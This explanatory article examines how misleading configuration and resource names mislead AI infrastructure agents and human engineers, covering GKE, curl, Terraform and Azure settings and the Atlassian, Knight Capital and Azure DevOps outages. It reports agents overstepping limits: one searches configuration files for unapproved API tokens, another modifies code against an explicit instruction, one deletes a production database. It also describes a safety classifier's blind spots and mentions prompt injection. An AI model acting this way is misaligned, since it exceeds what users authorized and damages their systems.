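# AI infrastructure agents and misleading configuration names

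## What names tell an agent about a system, and how they can be wrong

An infrastructure agent is a language model that runs commands and calls interfaces in a loop to manage servers, databases, networks or cloud accounts. Companies use these agents for work that operations engineers have long done by hand or with scripts, such as restarting a service, rolling back a faulty release or deleting old backups. Much of this work involves acting on named resources or changing a system's configuration, the named settings that control how it behaves. The agent often has little besides these names to judge by when it decides what a setting does or which database is safe to remove. Most names are accurate enough, but an agent that trusts a wrong one can delete or expose something that nobody meant to touch.

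### One turn of the loop

The AI company Anthropic defines agents as language models that use tools in a loop. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which many engineers also use on live systems. The model proposes a shell command, a file edit or an API call (a request from one program to another). A surrounding program, called the harness, runs the proposal and returns the result to the model. The loop repeats until the work is finished.

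An agent can receive very little information in one turn. In an invented example, an engineer writes that the cloud bill is too high and asks the agent to remove any test databases that nobody needs. The model receives this request as text, along with its general instructions and a description of its tools, and writes a command that lists the account's databases. The harness runs the command and adds the output to what the model reads next. The output has three lines: `orders-prod`, `orders-staging` and `orders-staging-2`. Production is the live system that customers use, and staging is the copy for testing. The model may well respond with a command that deletes `orders-staging-2`.

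The listing doesn't show which programs connect to that database or what data it holds. The agent could find out by listing the open connections or searching the live application's settings for the database's address. But each of those steps takes another turn, and the loop works just as well without them.

An agent's proposed action may be checked before it runs. For a long time a person did this by clicking "approve", and according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of the prompts. Since August 2026, a second model has screened actions by default on most Claude Code plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that checks each tool call and is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment.

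The classifier also has difficulty with names. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the output of earlier commands, mainly so that hostile text in it cannot influence the verdict. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never mentioned a particular job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job's identifier in a query or made it up. (An identifier is a name or code that refers to a variable, function, resource or account.) In the hypothetical example, the classifier might still stop the deletion of `orders-staging-2` because deleting a database is destructive, but it would have no list of connections to check the word "staging" against.

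### Why names weigh so heavily

Agents rely on names partly because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* also reports that recall gets worse as that text grows. The guide therefore recommends that agents keep lightweight identifiers, such as file paths and web links, and load the data behind them only when a task requires it. Until then, an agent has to infer what the data is from its identifier. Anthropic writes that "naming conventions hint at purpose", and so does a file's location. For example, a file called `test_utils.py` implies a different purpose in a `tests` folder than in `src/core_logic/`.

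Using names as hints is sensible, because an agent that read every file before changing one would get little done. But the agent can make mistakes if it treats those hints as facts. A setting called `delete_protection` may prevent every kind of deletion or only accidental deletion through a web console, and the agent won't know which unless it checks the code or the documentation.

People read systems in much the same way. *Linguistic antipatterns* (Arnaoudova, Di Penta and Antoniol, 2015) draws on Ruven Brooks's 1983 account of program understanding, in which a programmer starts with a vague hypothesis about what a program does, refines it from names and comments, and only sometimes inspects the code in detail. A wrong first reading tends to stick, an effect psychologists call anchoring. When Arnaoudova and her colleagues showed developers the code of a method called `isValid`, three developers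 assumed that it had two possible answers, although it had three. Misleading names also make code harder to read. *Towards a Model to Appraise and Suggest Identifier Names* (2021) cites an experiment by Fakhoury and colleagues in which developers' cognitive load rose when they reviewed code with mismatches of this type.

An engineer on the team has an advantage over the agent because they may remember that `orders-staging-2` went live last spring and was never renamed. In surveys by Arnaoudova and colleagues, developers new to the code judged the mismatched names poor or very poor 69% of the time, compared with 51% for developers who worked on the projects. The gap is only suggestive, because the two surveys used different examples and small groups (30 and 14 people). Still, it is plausible, as the researchers suggest, that insiders get used to some odd names and stop having trouble with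 them. An agent that starts a session without the team's history is like a developer new to the code.

There is also evidence that agents act on a plausible reading of an instruction when they could ask what it means. Ji and colleagues gave agents the same operations task with instructions that ranged from fully specifying a unique target to using phrases like "the old one", which fitted several candidates. Among the runs in which the agent acted, the share that touched a wrong object rose from 9.6% with the clearest instructions to 75.1% with the vaguest. In the logs, agents inferred a likely object from whatever was nearby and went ahead. Most of the tests used small models, and the instructions were vague rather than false, so the figures do not measure how often false names mislead agents. Experiments that alter the names in program code come closer to measuring that.

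### Four kinds of misleading name

A name is misleading if its ordinary reading differs from what the named thing does, covers or refers to. This is true whether or not the author meant to mislead, and even if the documentation explains exactly what the thing does. An uninformative name like `db7` at least gives the agent a reason to look further, while a name that seems clear but is wrong does not.

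Four kinds matter most for infrastructure. In the examples, scope is the set of resources that a permission or command can affect, and a token is a secret string that lets its holder call an API.

| What is wrong with the name | Invented example |
|---|---|
| It suggests a narrower scope than the real one | The token `staging-deploy` also works on production. |
| It promises protection that is absent | With `delete_protection` on, the web console refuses to delete a database, but the API deletes it. |
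| It refers to a different object than expected | `db-old` is the database that customers still use, because the team abandoned the move to `db-new`. |
| It suggests a harmless operation but changes state | The command `check-config` tests a configuration file and then loads it into the live server. |

Arnaoudova and her colleagues developed a similar classification for program code. They searched samples from three open-source Java projects for conflicts between names, comments and code, and called the recurring ones linguistic antipatterns. Their catalogue has 17 types in six groups. Three groups cover methods, the named operations of a program, that do more than their names or comments indicate, less than they indicate, or the opposite. The other three apply the same scheme to attributes, the named pieces of data. The method `getImageData`, for instance, sounds like a simple lookup but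 builds a new object on every call. The comment on an attribute called `INCLUDE_NAME_DEFAULT` describes it as a pattern for what to exclude.

Most of the infrastructure examples fit this scheme. `check-config` and `staging-deploy` do more than their names suggest. The catalogue entry closest to `staging-deploy` is an attribute with the singular name `target` that holds a whole collection, so a reader cannot tell whether a change affects one item or all of them. `delete_protection` does less than its name suggests, as do many methods in ordinary code. The researchers' detection tool flagged 621 of 896 validation methods, whose names start with words like "check" or "ensure", because they neither reported whether the check had succeeded nor documented how to find out.

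`db-old` does not fit because the researchers kept only conflicts between a single piece of code and its own name or documentation, and there may be nothing odd about `db-old` on its own. Its name is wrong because of what happened to another database. Someone who doubts `delete_protection` can read the documentation, or the code if the vendor publishes it, but to find out that `db-old` is misnamed, they have to check which database the live application is using.

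### How names go wrong without anyone lying

Few misleading names are meant to mislead. Arnaoudova and colleagues asked developers who knew the code how the mismatches between names and behavior had arisen. The most common cause, mentioned eight times, was that the two had once matched and then one changed. Developers attributed seven cases to a design choice or personal taste, five to too little thought, and two to reusing code without adapting the name. These numbers are small and concern program code, but the same causes could easily produce misleading names for servers and settings.

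A name can become wrong as a system evolves. For example, a script called `compress-logs` only compresses logs for its first two years. Then a disk fills up, and an engineer adds a line that deletes logs older than 30 days. The name stays because a dozen other scripts call it. The researchers noticed that developers similarly hesitate to rename things that other parts of a system look up by name. They pointed out 47 mismatches to project members, and the projects removed five.

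Reuse can also make a name wrong, because a system's role can change while its behavior stays the same. For example, a team might start using the server `test-3` for customers during an outage and never return it to testing.

Misleading names are probably harder to spot in copied environments. A team might clone its production setup to create a staging environment and change the names throughout, but miss one database address deep in a file. Everything in the new environment is then labeled "staging", including an application that writes to the production database.

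The last cause is that vendors use the same word for different things. At one hosting company "delete" may mean a soft delete, which the customer can undo for a set period, while at another it may mean immediate erasure. A language model's training data probably covers both meanings, and the model may apply the wrong one. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports 547 confirmed safety failures of coding agents, drawn from public issue reports. A misconfigured tool or API was a contributing factor in 134 of them (24.5%). The paper describes agents that configure integrations from what they learned in training without probing the actual system. In one case an agent added an Amazon storage library to a program on Cloudflare's platform without checking that the two were compatible, and the production system crashed. Although this was not a naming error, an agent with the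 same habit would also assume that "delete" has its usual meaning.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose, for illustration, that names are right 99 times in 100 and that an agent acts on 200 of them without checking any. The chance that all 200 are right is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one error is about 87%. On average, the agent will make two errors, and the chance that it has made at least one passes 50% at the 69th name.

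The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they often cluster. A badly cloned environment might contain ten wrong names while a carefully kept one contains none. For the same average error rate, clustering makes a given agent less likely to encounter any error, but agents that do encounter one tend to encounter more.

Many wrong guesses produce only an error message or a change that someone can reverse. If one wrong name in twenty leads to a permanent loss, the chance of at least one such loss over the 200 names is about 10%. If the agent verifies each name and catches nine errors out of ten, the chance of at least one error falls from 87% to about 18%.

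The assumed rate of one in 100 does not seem unreasonable when loosely compared with program code. The scan by Arnaoudova and colleagues produced 10,072 flags across roughly 212,000 methods and attributes, or nearly five per hundred. About 72% of the tool's flags are correct, which would leave between three and four real mismatches per hundred. Many of those are trivial, such as a "set" method that also returns a value, and names in infrastructure could be more or less accurate than names in code.

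### Failures that look similar

A misleading name is only one possible reason for an agent to delete the wrong thing. One way to test for it is to ask whether the same action would have been right if the name had been accurate. If `orders-staging-2` had really been an unused test database, deleting it would have been what the engineer wanted, so the name explains much of that failure.

A better name does not help when an agent ignores a clear instruction. Al Hasan and Biswas found this failure in 221 of the 547 incidents, more than any other. In one of them, a developer told the agent "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code", but the agent changed a configuration file and the system failed to start.

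Better names also wouldn't do much about an agent that exceeds its task. Anthropic calls this overeager behavior and describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other API tokens. The user hadn't approved the use of other tokens, so accurate names wouldn't have made it acceptable. Anthropic lists "honest mistakes" separately. Its example is close to the subject of this section, with an agent assuming that a resource is only for testing when other people also use it.

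Investigators cannot always tell from the damage alone which of these causes was responsible. Ji and colleagues distinguish actions on a wrong target from actions that go beyond the necessary scope, and a misleading name can lead to either. An agent may delete the wrong database because it trusts the name `db-old`, or run a command that affects far more than it should because it trusts the name `staging-deploy`. From the outside, the second error looks just like overreach, so investigators need the agent's log to see how it interpreted the name. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) has separate categories for errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. A misinterpreted name belongs under understanding, because the agent reads the characters correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from them.

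Deception by an attacker is a separate problem. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, distinguishes accidental damage by agents from prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in content that the agent reads. He worries more about prompt injection. An attacker can choose a misleading name too, but the defenses differ. Anthropic scans tool results for text that looks like an attempt to take over the agent, and an out-of-date "staging" label contains no such text.

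Some failures are hard to attribute to a misleading name. A user of Claude Code asked it to cancel "my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job's name may have been accurate; the agent's mistake was to assume that a similar name meant the job was the user's. Other incidents have several causes, among them the PocketOS deletion of 2026, in which an agent working on a staging task deleted a production database. Analyzing these means considering each cause separately, by asking what would have happened if the name had been accurate, or if the name had stayed the same but the permissions had been tighter or the backup separate.

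## Cloud and security settings whose names promise more protection than they give

Misleading names are easiest to study in widely used products, because anyone can compare a setting's name with the vendor's documentation. Four settings, in products from Google, curl, HashiCorp and Microsoft, sound more protective than they are. Human administrators and developers made most of the known mistakes with these settings, some of them years before infrastructure agents existed. An agent could misread the same names, though it may also have read warnings about them.

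### `system:authenticated` in Google Kubernetes Engine

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running applications across a group of machines, called a cluster. Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE) is Google's hosted version.

To grant permissions on a Kubernetes cluster, an administrator first writes a role, which lists allowed actions and the kinds of resource they apply to. A role might allow reading "secrets", the objects in which Kubernetes keeps passwords and tokens. The role does nothing until the administrator creates a binding, which attaches it to a user or group. According to Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* (role-based access control), a binding can cover one namespace, a named subdivision of the cluster, or all of them.

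When a requester proves its identity by any accepted method, Kubernetes automatically adds it to the group `system:authenticated`. Binding a role to this group therefore gives the role to everyone who can log in, and the number of people depends on whose logins the cluster accepts.

Orca Security, a cloud security company, wrote in January 2024 that administrators probably took the group's name to mean that it held only identities their own organization had verified. An administrator with hundreds of users might then bind a role to the whole group to save work. The assumption was reasonable for anyone who had used Amazon's or Microsoft's hosted Kubernetes, where only defined identities can log in.

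On GKE, the `system:authenticated` group includes anyone with a Google account, even a stranger with a new Gmail address. Google Cloud customers can give any Google account a role in their projects, so GKE accepts the account's identity first and then checks whether it has permissions on the cluster. Google Cloud now warns that the group "isn't meaningfully different" from `system:unauthenticated`, the group for requests with no login.

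Orca's researchers created a GKE cluster with default settings and requested some basic technical information from it without logging in. The request failed, but it succeeded when they used a token for an ordinary Google account, which they got from a public Google page for developers. This was harmless, because the default roles reveal little. But where an administrator had allowed the group to read every resource, an outsider could list all the cluster's secrets. Another default role lets members of the group list their own permissions, so an attacker wouldn't have to guess them. The audit log recorded the visitor as a 21-digit number, which only Google could match to an email address.

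To find out how common the mistake was, Orca wrote a short script that looked for GKE clusters in a known range of internet addresses and identified those that gave custom roles to this group. In a week it scanned more than 250,000 clusters, by Orca's estimate about 2% of all GKE clusters. About 1,300 (0.5%) were potentially vulnerable. In 108, any Google user could take full control, list all secrets, or change and delete resources throughout the cluster.

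One exposed environment belonged to a NASDAQ-listed company. The Stack's *A NASDAQ-listed firm left its Kubernetes clusters perilously exposed* reports that an attacker could have found Amazon cloud credentials in a script there, along with administrator passwords for several internal systems. Orca knew of no public record of a large-scale attack that used this route.

The scan counted bindings but could not show why they existed. Orca calls the misconception only "likely" widespread, and some of the 1,300 clusters may have had such bindings for other reasons. Installed software can also create them. Sealed Secrets, a popular package for encrypting passwords, binds a role to `system:authenticated` so that its command-line tool can fetch an encryption key. Contributors discussing this on GitHub considered it undesirable on GKE but thought it exposed nothing damaging.

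It is hard to believe that anyone knowingly gave every Gmail user full control of a cluster, so the group's name probably explains much of what happened in the 108 worst cases. But the name isn't the only cause. Even if the group had contained only employees, binding it to the most powerful role would have been careless, though far less dangerous, because it would have given every employee full control.

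### What Google changed

Google did not change who belongs to the group. In its *Security bulletins*, Google Cloud confirmed the figures of 1,300 and 108 but called the group "working as intended". It argued that authentication only establishes who a user is, while authorization decides what the user may do. On this view the name is literally accurate, since everyone in the group has authenticated, but administrators had read "authenticated" as "belonging to their own organization". Orca accepted that customers are responsible for the permissions they grant, and reported that changing the group's membership would have broken GKE's design.

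Instead, Google restricted what customers can bind to the group. GKE version 1.28, which was already available when the bulletin appeared, blocks new bindings between the group and `cluster-admin`, the role that allows everything. Google also emailed customers with bindings to this group or to the two groups that cover requests without a login, and added rules that detect new bindings. Since version 1.30.1, administrators can block all non-default bindings to `system:authenticated`. The security company Tenable publishes an audit rule for the same mistake, *4.1.10 Avoid non-default bindings to system:authenticated*.

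The name of the flag that turns on the newer block, `--no-enable-insecure-binding-system-authenticated`, can itself mislead. Google Cloud cautions that updating an existing cluster with this flag does not delete the bindings that are already there, so someone still has to find and remove them. An administrator going by the name might reasonably conclude that the cluster no longer has any such bindings.

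The simplest check is to list the bindings that mention the `system:authenticated` group. Google Cloud provides one command for cluster-wide bindings, which on a clean cluster returns only the defaults `system:basic-user`, `system:discovery` and `system:public-info-viewer`. A second command lists bindings within single namespaces and should return nothing. Both commands are read-only, so an agent can run them without risk. But they don't show who belongs to the group, so an agent that finds a custom role there and believes "authenticated" means "employee" will see nothing wrong. It also needs the documentation's one-sentence definition of the group.

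### `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` in curl

The GKE name misled people about who was in a group, whereas the name of a curl setting misled developers about what kind of value the setting accepted. Programs use curl's library, libcurl, to send and fetch data over networks. When a program opens a secure connection, the server presents a certificate. The library should check that a trusted authority issued the certificate and that the certificate names the server the program wanted to reach. Without the second check, an attacker who controls part of the network can present a valid certificate for an unrelated domain and read everything the program sends.

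In curl, `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER` controls the first check and `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` controls the second. They look like a pair of yes/no switches, and the first one behaves like one. But in 2012 the second took a number with three meanings:

| Value | What curl checked in 2012 |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about the name |
| 1 | That the certificate contained some name |
| 2 (the default) | That the name matched the server |

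PHP, a language common on web servers, converts `true` to 1 when a setting expects a number. A developer who set `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` to `true` therefore replaced the safe default with a check that almost any certificate would pass. There was no error message, and ordinary connections kept working.

*The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, 2012) reports this mistake in payment software that Amazon and PayPal supplied to online shops. The researchers redirected programs to their own attack server, which presented certificates the programs should have rejected, including a valid one for an unrelated domain. When a program connected anyway, they examined its code to find out why. Amazon's PHP library set both options to `true`, as did the code that shops used to confirm that a payment notice came from Amazon. The researchers warned that attackers might exploit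 the mistake in the confirmation code to get goods without paying.

PayPal's developers made the mistake while fixing another. An earlier version of their PHP library had set both options to `FALSE`, which turned off all checking. In April 2012 PayPal released a version that set both to `TRUE`, which restored the first check but left the second one broken.

The setting's name explains most of this failure, and PHP's silent conversion of `true` to 1 explains the rest. Permissions and backups played no part. These developers were trying to turn protection on, and their code would have been correct if the setting had been the switch it appeared to be.

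People disagreed about who was at fault. Georgiev and colleagues called the interface "almost perversely bad", partly because two options with similar names took different types of value. Horowitz (2012) replied on curl's mailing list that curl's defaults were secure and that developers needed no extra code to use it safely. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, complained in *libcurl claimed to be dangerous* (2012) that the researchers had not reported the problem before publishing. Stenberg also wrote that the option had worked this way for over ten years without an objection, and that changing it could break existing programs.

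The manual did explain the three values, but developers at two large payment companies still got them wrong. Less than a month after that reply, on November 20, 2012, Stenberg's project released version 7.28.1, which rejected the value 1 with an error and left the setting as it was. A program that ignored the error would normally keep the safe default. According to curl's documentation, versions from 7.66.0 onward treat 1 and 2 as the same, so although the setting's name never changed, `true` now does what the developers at Amazon and PayPal had expected.

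The easiest check is to find out which version of the library is installed and read the manual entry for the option, which includes this history. A connection test is better because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the manual. The agent points the program at a test server whose certificate has the wrong name. If the connection succeeds, the program's check of the certificate name is off or too weak.

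### `prevent_destroy` in Terraform

curl's developers could repair their setting by making it do what the name suggested. Terraform's `prevent_destroy` would be harder to repair, because it already does what its name suggests most of the time. Terraform, a tool from the company HashiCorp, creates, changes and destroys infrastructure to match written configuration files. Each resource has its own block of text in those files. Terraform also keeps a state file, its record of which real resources it manages.

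An engineer who wants to protect a production database can add `prevent_destroy = true` to its Terraform block. As long as the line is there, Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy the database, and even `terraform destroy` fails. An engineer would naturally read the setting more broadly, to mean that Terraform will never destroy the database.

The protection disappears if someone removes the whole block because, according to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, Terraform does not record `prevent_destroy` in the state file. On its next run, Terraform finds the database in the state file but no block for it in the configuration, and schedules the database for deletion. HashiCorp's documentation for version 1.1.3, which Go Mod Viewer hosts, said more explicitly that the protection lasts only while the argument "remains present in the configuration".

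This makes some sense, because removing a block is the normal way to tell Terraform that a resource should no longer exist, and a team that wants to retire a database needs a way to do it. But people and agents also remove blocks for other reasons. An agent might delete a block that looks unused while tidying the files, or move one to another project.

Renaming a block can have the same effect. Suppose an agent notices that a block called `old_db` describes the live database and renames it `orders_db` to correct the misleading name. Unless the agent also records the move in the configuration, Terraform plans to delete the live database and create a new, empty one. The line `prevent_destroy = true` then protects only the new database.

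The name is only part of the cause in such a case, because someone also has to remove or rename the block and apply the change without noticing what it will do. Terraform prints a plan before it acts, and the easiest check is to search that plan for the word "destroy". The setting has no effect outside Terraform, so it cannot stop a person or an agent from deleting the database through the cloud provider's console or API. Protection against that has to come from the provider's own settings.

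### The Azure SQL firewall option

Azure SQL, Microsoft's hosted database service, gives each database server a firewall that controls which network addresses may connect. One firewall setting is labeled "Allow Azure services and resources to access this server". An administrator whose web application also runs on Azure would probably read this as permission for their own company's services to connect.

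The option actually allows connections from all of Azure. Microsoft warns in its documentation that these include connections from other customers' subscriptions (the accounts they use to rent Azure resources). Anyone can rent a machine on Azure, so the firewall no longer keeps out an attacker who rents one.

This option does not open the database by itself, because a stranger who gets through the firewall still needs a valid login. It becomes dangerous when combined with another problem, such as a weak or leaked password. In a break-in, the misleading label would explain why the attacker could reach the server, but the attacker would still have needed the password to get in.

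The easiest check is to list the server's firewall rules, where the option appears as a rule whose first and last addresses are both `0.0.0.0`. Azure gives this range a special meaning, but an agent might read it as an ordinary range covering a single address that no real machine uses, and dismiss the rule as an empty placeholder. When an administrator turns the option on in the web portal, Azure names the rule `AllowAllWindowsAzureIps`, which is more accurate than the option's label.

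### Famous names and local names

People have written publicly about these four settings for years, which isn't true of most misleading names. A language model was probably trained on some of that material, so it may, without looking anything up, correctly interpret `system:authenticated` as including every Gmail user.

Companies also write this knowledge into instructions for agents. Kortix's *GKE Security*, a file that an agent can load before it works on GKE, advises binding roles to specific groups or service accounts (identities for programs), and never to `system:authenticated`. An agent that follows this advice will avoid the mistake even if it doesn't understand the name.

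Public warnings don't cover names that exist in only one organization, such as a company's `staging-deploy` token that also works on production. The agent can learn about that access only from the company's own systems or from a colleague who remembers it. If models handle famous misnomers mainly by recalling warnings, local names should be harder for them. This is a plausible inference from how models learn, but there are several reasons to doubt that models handle even famous names safely.

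Public text can repeat the mistake that a setting's name suggests. A tutorial on the website adhdecode says Terraform will halt with an error if readers apply a configuration that removes a resource protected by `prevent_destroy`. HashiCorp's documentation says it won't. A model could have learned from either, and the tutorial's version may be easier to believe because it fits the name better.

A model's knowledge can also be out of date. A 2012 warning that `true` weakens curl's hostname check was correct then but is wrong for current versions. An agent that followed it today would do little harm, since it would only replace `true` with 2. An outdated belief about GKE could matter more. An agent that has learned that Google blocks dangerous bindings may not know that the block in version 1.28 covers only one role, or that older bindings remain in place.

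This could happen even with good instructions, such as those in the Kortix file. An agent following them would read the cluster's `rbacBindingConfig` to verify that insecure bindings are disabled. If someone updated the cluster after creating it, that setting can be correct while an old binding still gives strangers access. The file separately recommends reviewing the bindings themselves, which would find the problem.

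An agent may know a fact and still fail to use it at the right moment, as human developers sometimes do. Georgiev and colleagues describe a warning that Python's urllib module did not check certificates. The warning appeared in a bright pink box on the front page of the module's documentation, yet developers used urllib in programs that needed high security. A model might likewise explain the GKE problem correctly when asked, but write the dangerous binding while working on another task.

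An agent can also use a well-known name without seeing it. If it installs Sealed Secrets, it may create a binding to `system:authenticated` without writing that name, because the name is already in the package's files. The agent would have to inspect what the package creates before its knowledge of the name could help.

For local names, a team can leave a note about its misleading token where agents will read it, much as the Kortix file does for GKE. An unfamiliar name might even make an agent more careful, since the agent has more reason to look it up than it would a familiar one.

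A direct test would give agents the same misleading group under two names. Researchers could build a simulated cluster in which the group includes outsiders, and call it `system:authenticated` for half of the agents and an invented name, such as `corp:verified`, for the other half. The documentation would describe the group accurately in both cases. Researchers would then record how often agents mistakenly gave outsiders access by binding a role to the group, and how often they checked its membership first. If agents avoided the mistake only under the well-known name, and without looking anything up, they were probably relying on memory. That would give little reason to expect them to handle a company's private names safely.

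## Atlassian, Knight Capital and Azure DevOps: outages before AI agents

Engineers running ordinary scripts have made the same kinds of mistake as infrastructure agents. The software company Atlassian deleted hundreds of its customers' sites in 2022. The trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes of faulty trading in 2012, and Microsoft deleted 17 of its own production databases in 2023. None of these incidents involved an AI agent. The engineers were working on their own companies' systems, so unlike the developers who misread curl's security settings, they did not depend on an outside vendor's description.

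### Atlassian deletes 883 sites

Atlassian makes Jira and Confluence, which companies use to track work and share documents. Each customer has a site containing all its licensed products. In 2021 Atlassian built the functions of an app called Insight into one of its main products, and then needed to remove the standalone app from the sites that still had it. According to the post-incident review by Atlassian (2022), its engineers used an existing script that worked through a list of IDs.

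One team requested the deletion and another ran it. The requesting team supplied the IDs of the sites where the app was installed instead of the IDs of the app itself. The deletion API accepted both kinds of ID and deleted whatever the ID referred to, without warning whether that was an app or a whole site.

On April 5, 2022, the script ran for 23 minutes and deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script deleted the sites through a standard workflow. A customer opened the first support ticket eight minutes after the script started. If the script deleted sites at an even pace, nearly 600 of them still existed at that point, but Atlassian began its major-incident process only after the script had finished.

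Atlassian had checked the script in three ways. Colleagues reviewed which API endpoint it called and how, but not what the IDs referred to. Engineers tested it in staging, where the customers' IDs did not exist, so the test could not have exposed the mistake. They then ran it in production on 30 sites, and it removed the app with no side effects. But Atlassian had collected the correct IDs for those sites before the misunderstanding between the teams. The trial showed that the script worked, but it did not test the next list, which contained the wrong IDs.

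Atlassian's script deleted the wrong things because the list contained site IDs, while the engineers running it believed it contained app IDs. With app IDs, the script would have deleted exactly what Atlassian wanted. A reviewer could have found the mistake by looking up a single ID. A trial with one ID from the new list would also have revealed it, but would have deleted one customer's site.

In a statement quoted in iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*, Atlassian's technology chief, Sri Viswanath, described another error besides the use of the wrong IDs. He said the script could either mark something for deletion, which left it recoverable, or delete it permanently, and the engineers ran it in the wrong mode. Atlassian's full review lists only two problems, the wrong IDs and the missing warning. But if Viswanath was right, running the script on the same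 wrong list in the recoverable mode would probably have caused a much shorter outage.

Atlassian had backups, but it had never restored a large batch of sites at once. Its engineers first created a new site for each deleted one. The new sites had new identifiers, but many other systems had stored the old ones, so the engineers had to update large amounts of data to match. This method took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch, and the whole job would have taken three weeks. On April 9 they proposed recreating the deleted records under their old identifiers, which removed over half of the steps. They restored 771 of the 883 sites this way. The first customers got their sites back on April 8 and the last on April 18.

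The script had also deleted contact details for the sites' administrators. Customers could not easily report the problem because the support form asked for a valid site address, and theirs no longer existed. Atlassian said each customer ultimately lost no more than five minutes of data, although it had to do further repairs for 57 customers whose databases it had first restored to an earlier point.

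Afterwards Atlassian blocked bulk deletion of sites and promised to make soft deletion universal. Engineers would have to try any new kind of deletion on Atlassian's own sites first, extend it to customers in stages, and test beforehand that they could reverse it. The company also promised to automate large restorations and keep copies of customer contacts elsewhere. Its *PIR update August 2022* (2022) repeated the promise of stronger deletion controls. Its *PIR update November 2022* (2022) reported that Atlassian had reduced the number of services that could perform deletions and was preparing a delay before a site's deletion took effect.

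Most of these changes limit the damage a wrong ID can cause. The most direct fix would have been to make the API distinguish between an app and a site, but that was not among Atlassian's four headline commitments.

### Knight Capital reuses a flag

Each Atlassian site ID referred to the same site everywhere, but one setting at Knight Capital meant two things at the same time, depending on the server.

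Knight was a large American broker. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent those to exchanges. The account of what went wrong comes from *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued as part of a settlement. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the SEC's findings.

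Until 2003 Knight used a router function called Power Peg. A flag, a setting that is either on or off, activated it. As exchanges filled the child orders, a counter added up the shares and stopped Power Peg once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. Power Peg could still run, but it would no longer stop once the parent order was filled.

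In 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to begin on August 1. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the old flag to turn the new code on. Starting on July 27, technicians installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but one technician missed a server. Setting the flag to "yes" would now start the new program on seven servers but still start Power Peg on the eighth.

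When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server began sending child orders continuously. Knight made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes from 212 parent orders. This left it holding billions of dollars of shares it hadn't meant to buy and owing billions of dollars of shares it hadn't meant to sell. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million and brought the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The $12 million settlement was the SEC's first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013).

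Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, presumably to return to a version they trusted. This made things worse, because orders with the flag set to "yes" kept arriving, and without the new code those servers ran Power Peg as well.

Knight had changed what the flag meant, but not on every server. A clearer name would not have helped much, since any name would have been wrong on some of them. A new flag probably would have prevented the disaster, because the old code on the eighth server would not have started Power Peg in response to it. But the reused flag was only one of several necessary causes, which also included someone missing a server and Knight leaving a broken function in place for years. Nothing stopped the trading automatically, either. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but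 Knight hadn't connected that limit to any control that could halt orders.

The SEC concluded that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have caught the missed server, and that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the broken counter. Knight had another chance to catch the problem on the morning of August 1. From about 8:01, nearly an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Someone who did open one could have taken the wording as good news, since Knight had retired Power Peg.

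### Azure DevOps deletes a server to remove a snapshot

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for storing code and managing software projects. Its engineers sometimes take a snapshot of a production database to investigate a problem or test an improvement, and a background job deletes old snapshots every day. In 2023 the engineers replaced an outdated code library for managing Azure resources with its successor. This meant rewriting many API calls, and they put the changes into one large pull request, a set of code changes proposed for review.

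Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft Azure outage in Brazil caused by typo* quotes Eric Mattingly, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, who explained that the update had replaced the snapshot job's call to delete a database with one to delete the server hosting it. An Azure SQL server can host many databases, and deleting it deletes them all. Mahmoud (2021) had warned customers about this in *Learning from Expertise #5*, on Microsoft's database support blog, adding that automation tools such as Terraform often caused such accidents and that Microsoft did not officially support restoring a deleted server.

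On May 24, 2023, the job found an old snapshot in the South Brazil region and deleted its server, along with 17 production databases. The outage lasted from 12:10 to 22:31 UTC. Microsoft noticed it within 20 minutes but took almost four hours to identify the cause, according to TechRadar's *Major Microsoft Azure outage was caused by a simple typo*. The DevOps team needed Azure's SQL team to restore the server. Some databases had an older type of backup, and copying them between regions added several hours. The web servers then kept restarting, and each warm-up took about 90 minutes. No customer data was lost.

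News reports called the error a typo, and the requests to delete a database and to delete a server do look alike. According to Microsoft's reference pages, the web address for deleting a database ends with the server's name followed by the database's name (*Databases*), while the address for deleting a server ends with the server's name (*Servers*). The snapshot job used a code library, so the error didn't necessarily involve shortening an address like this, but the comparison shows how a shorter request can delete far more.

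Neither operation has a misleading name. The job was still supposed to delete snapshots but now deleted servers, so its description had become wrong, as `compress-logs` did in the earlier example. The wrong description explains little of the outage, though, because the job ran on a schedule and nobody chose to run it because of its name. Where the snapshot was stored mattered more, since the damage would have been slight if the snapshot had been on its own server.

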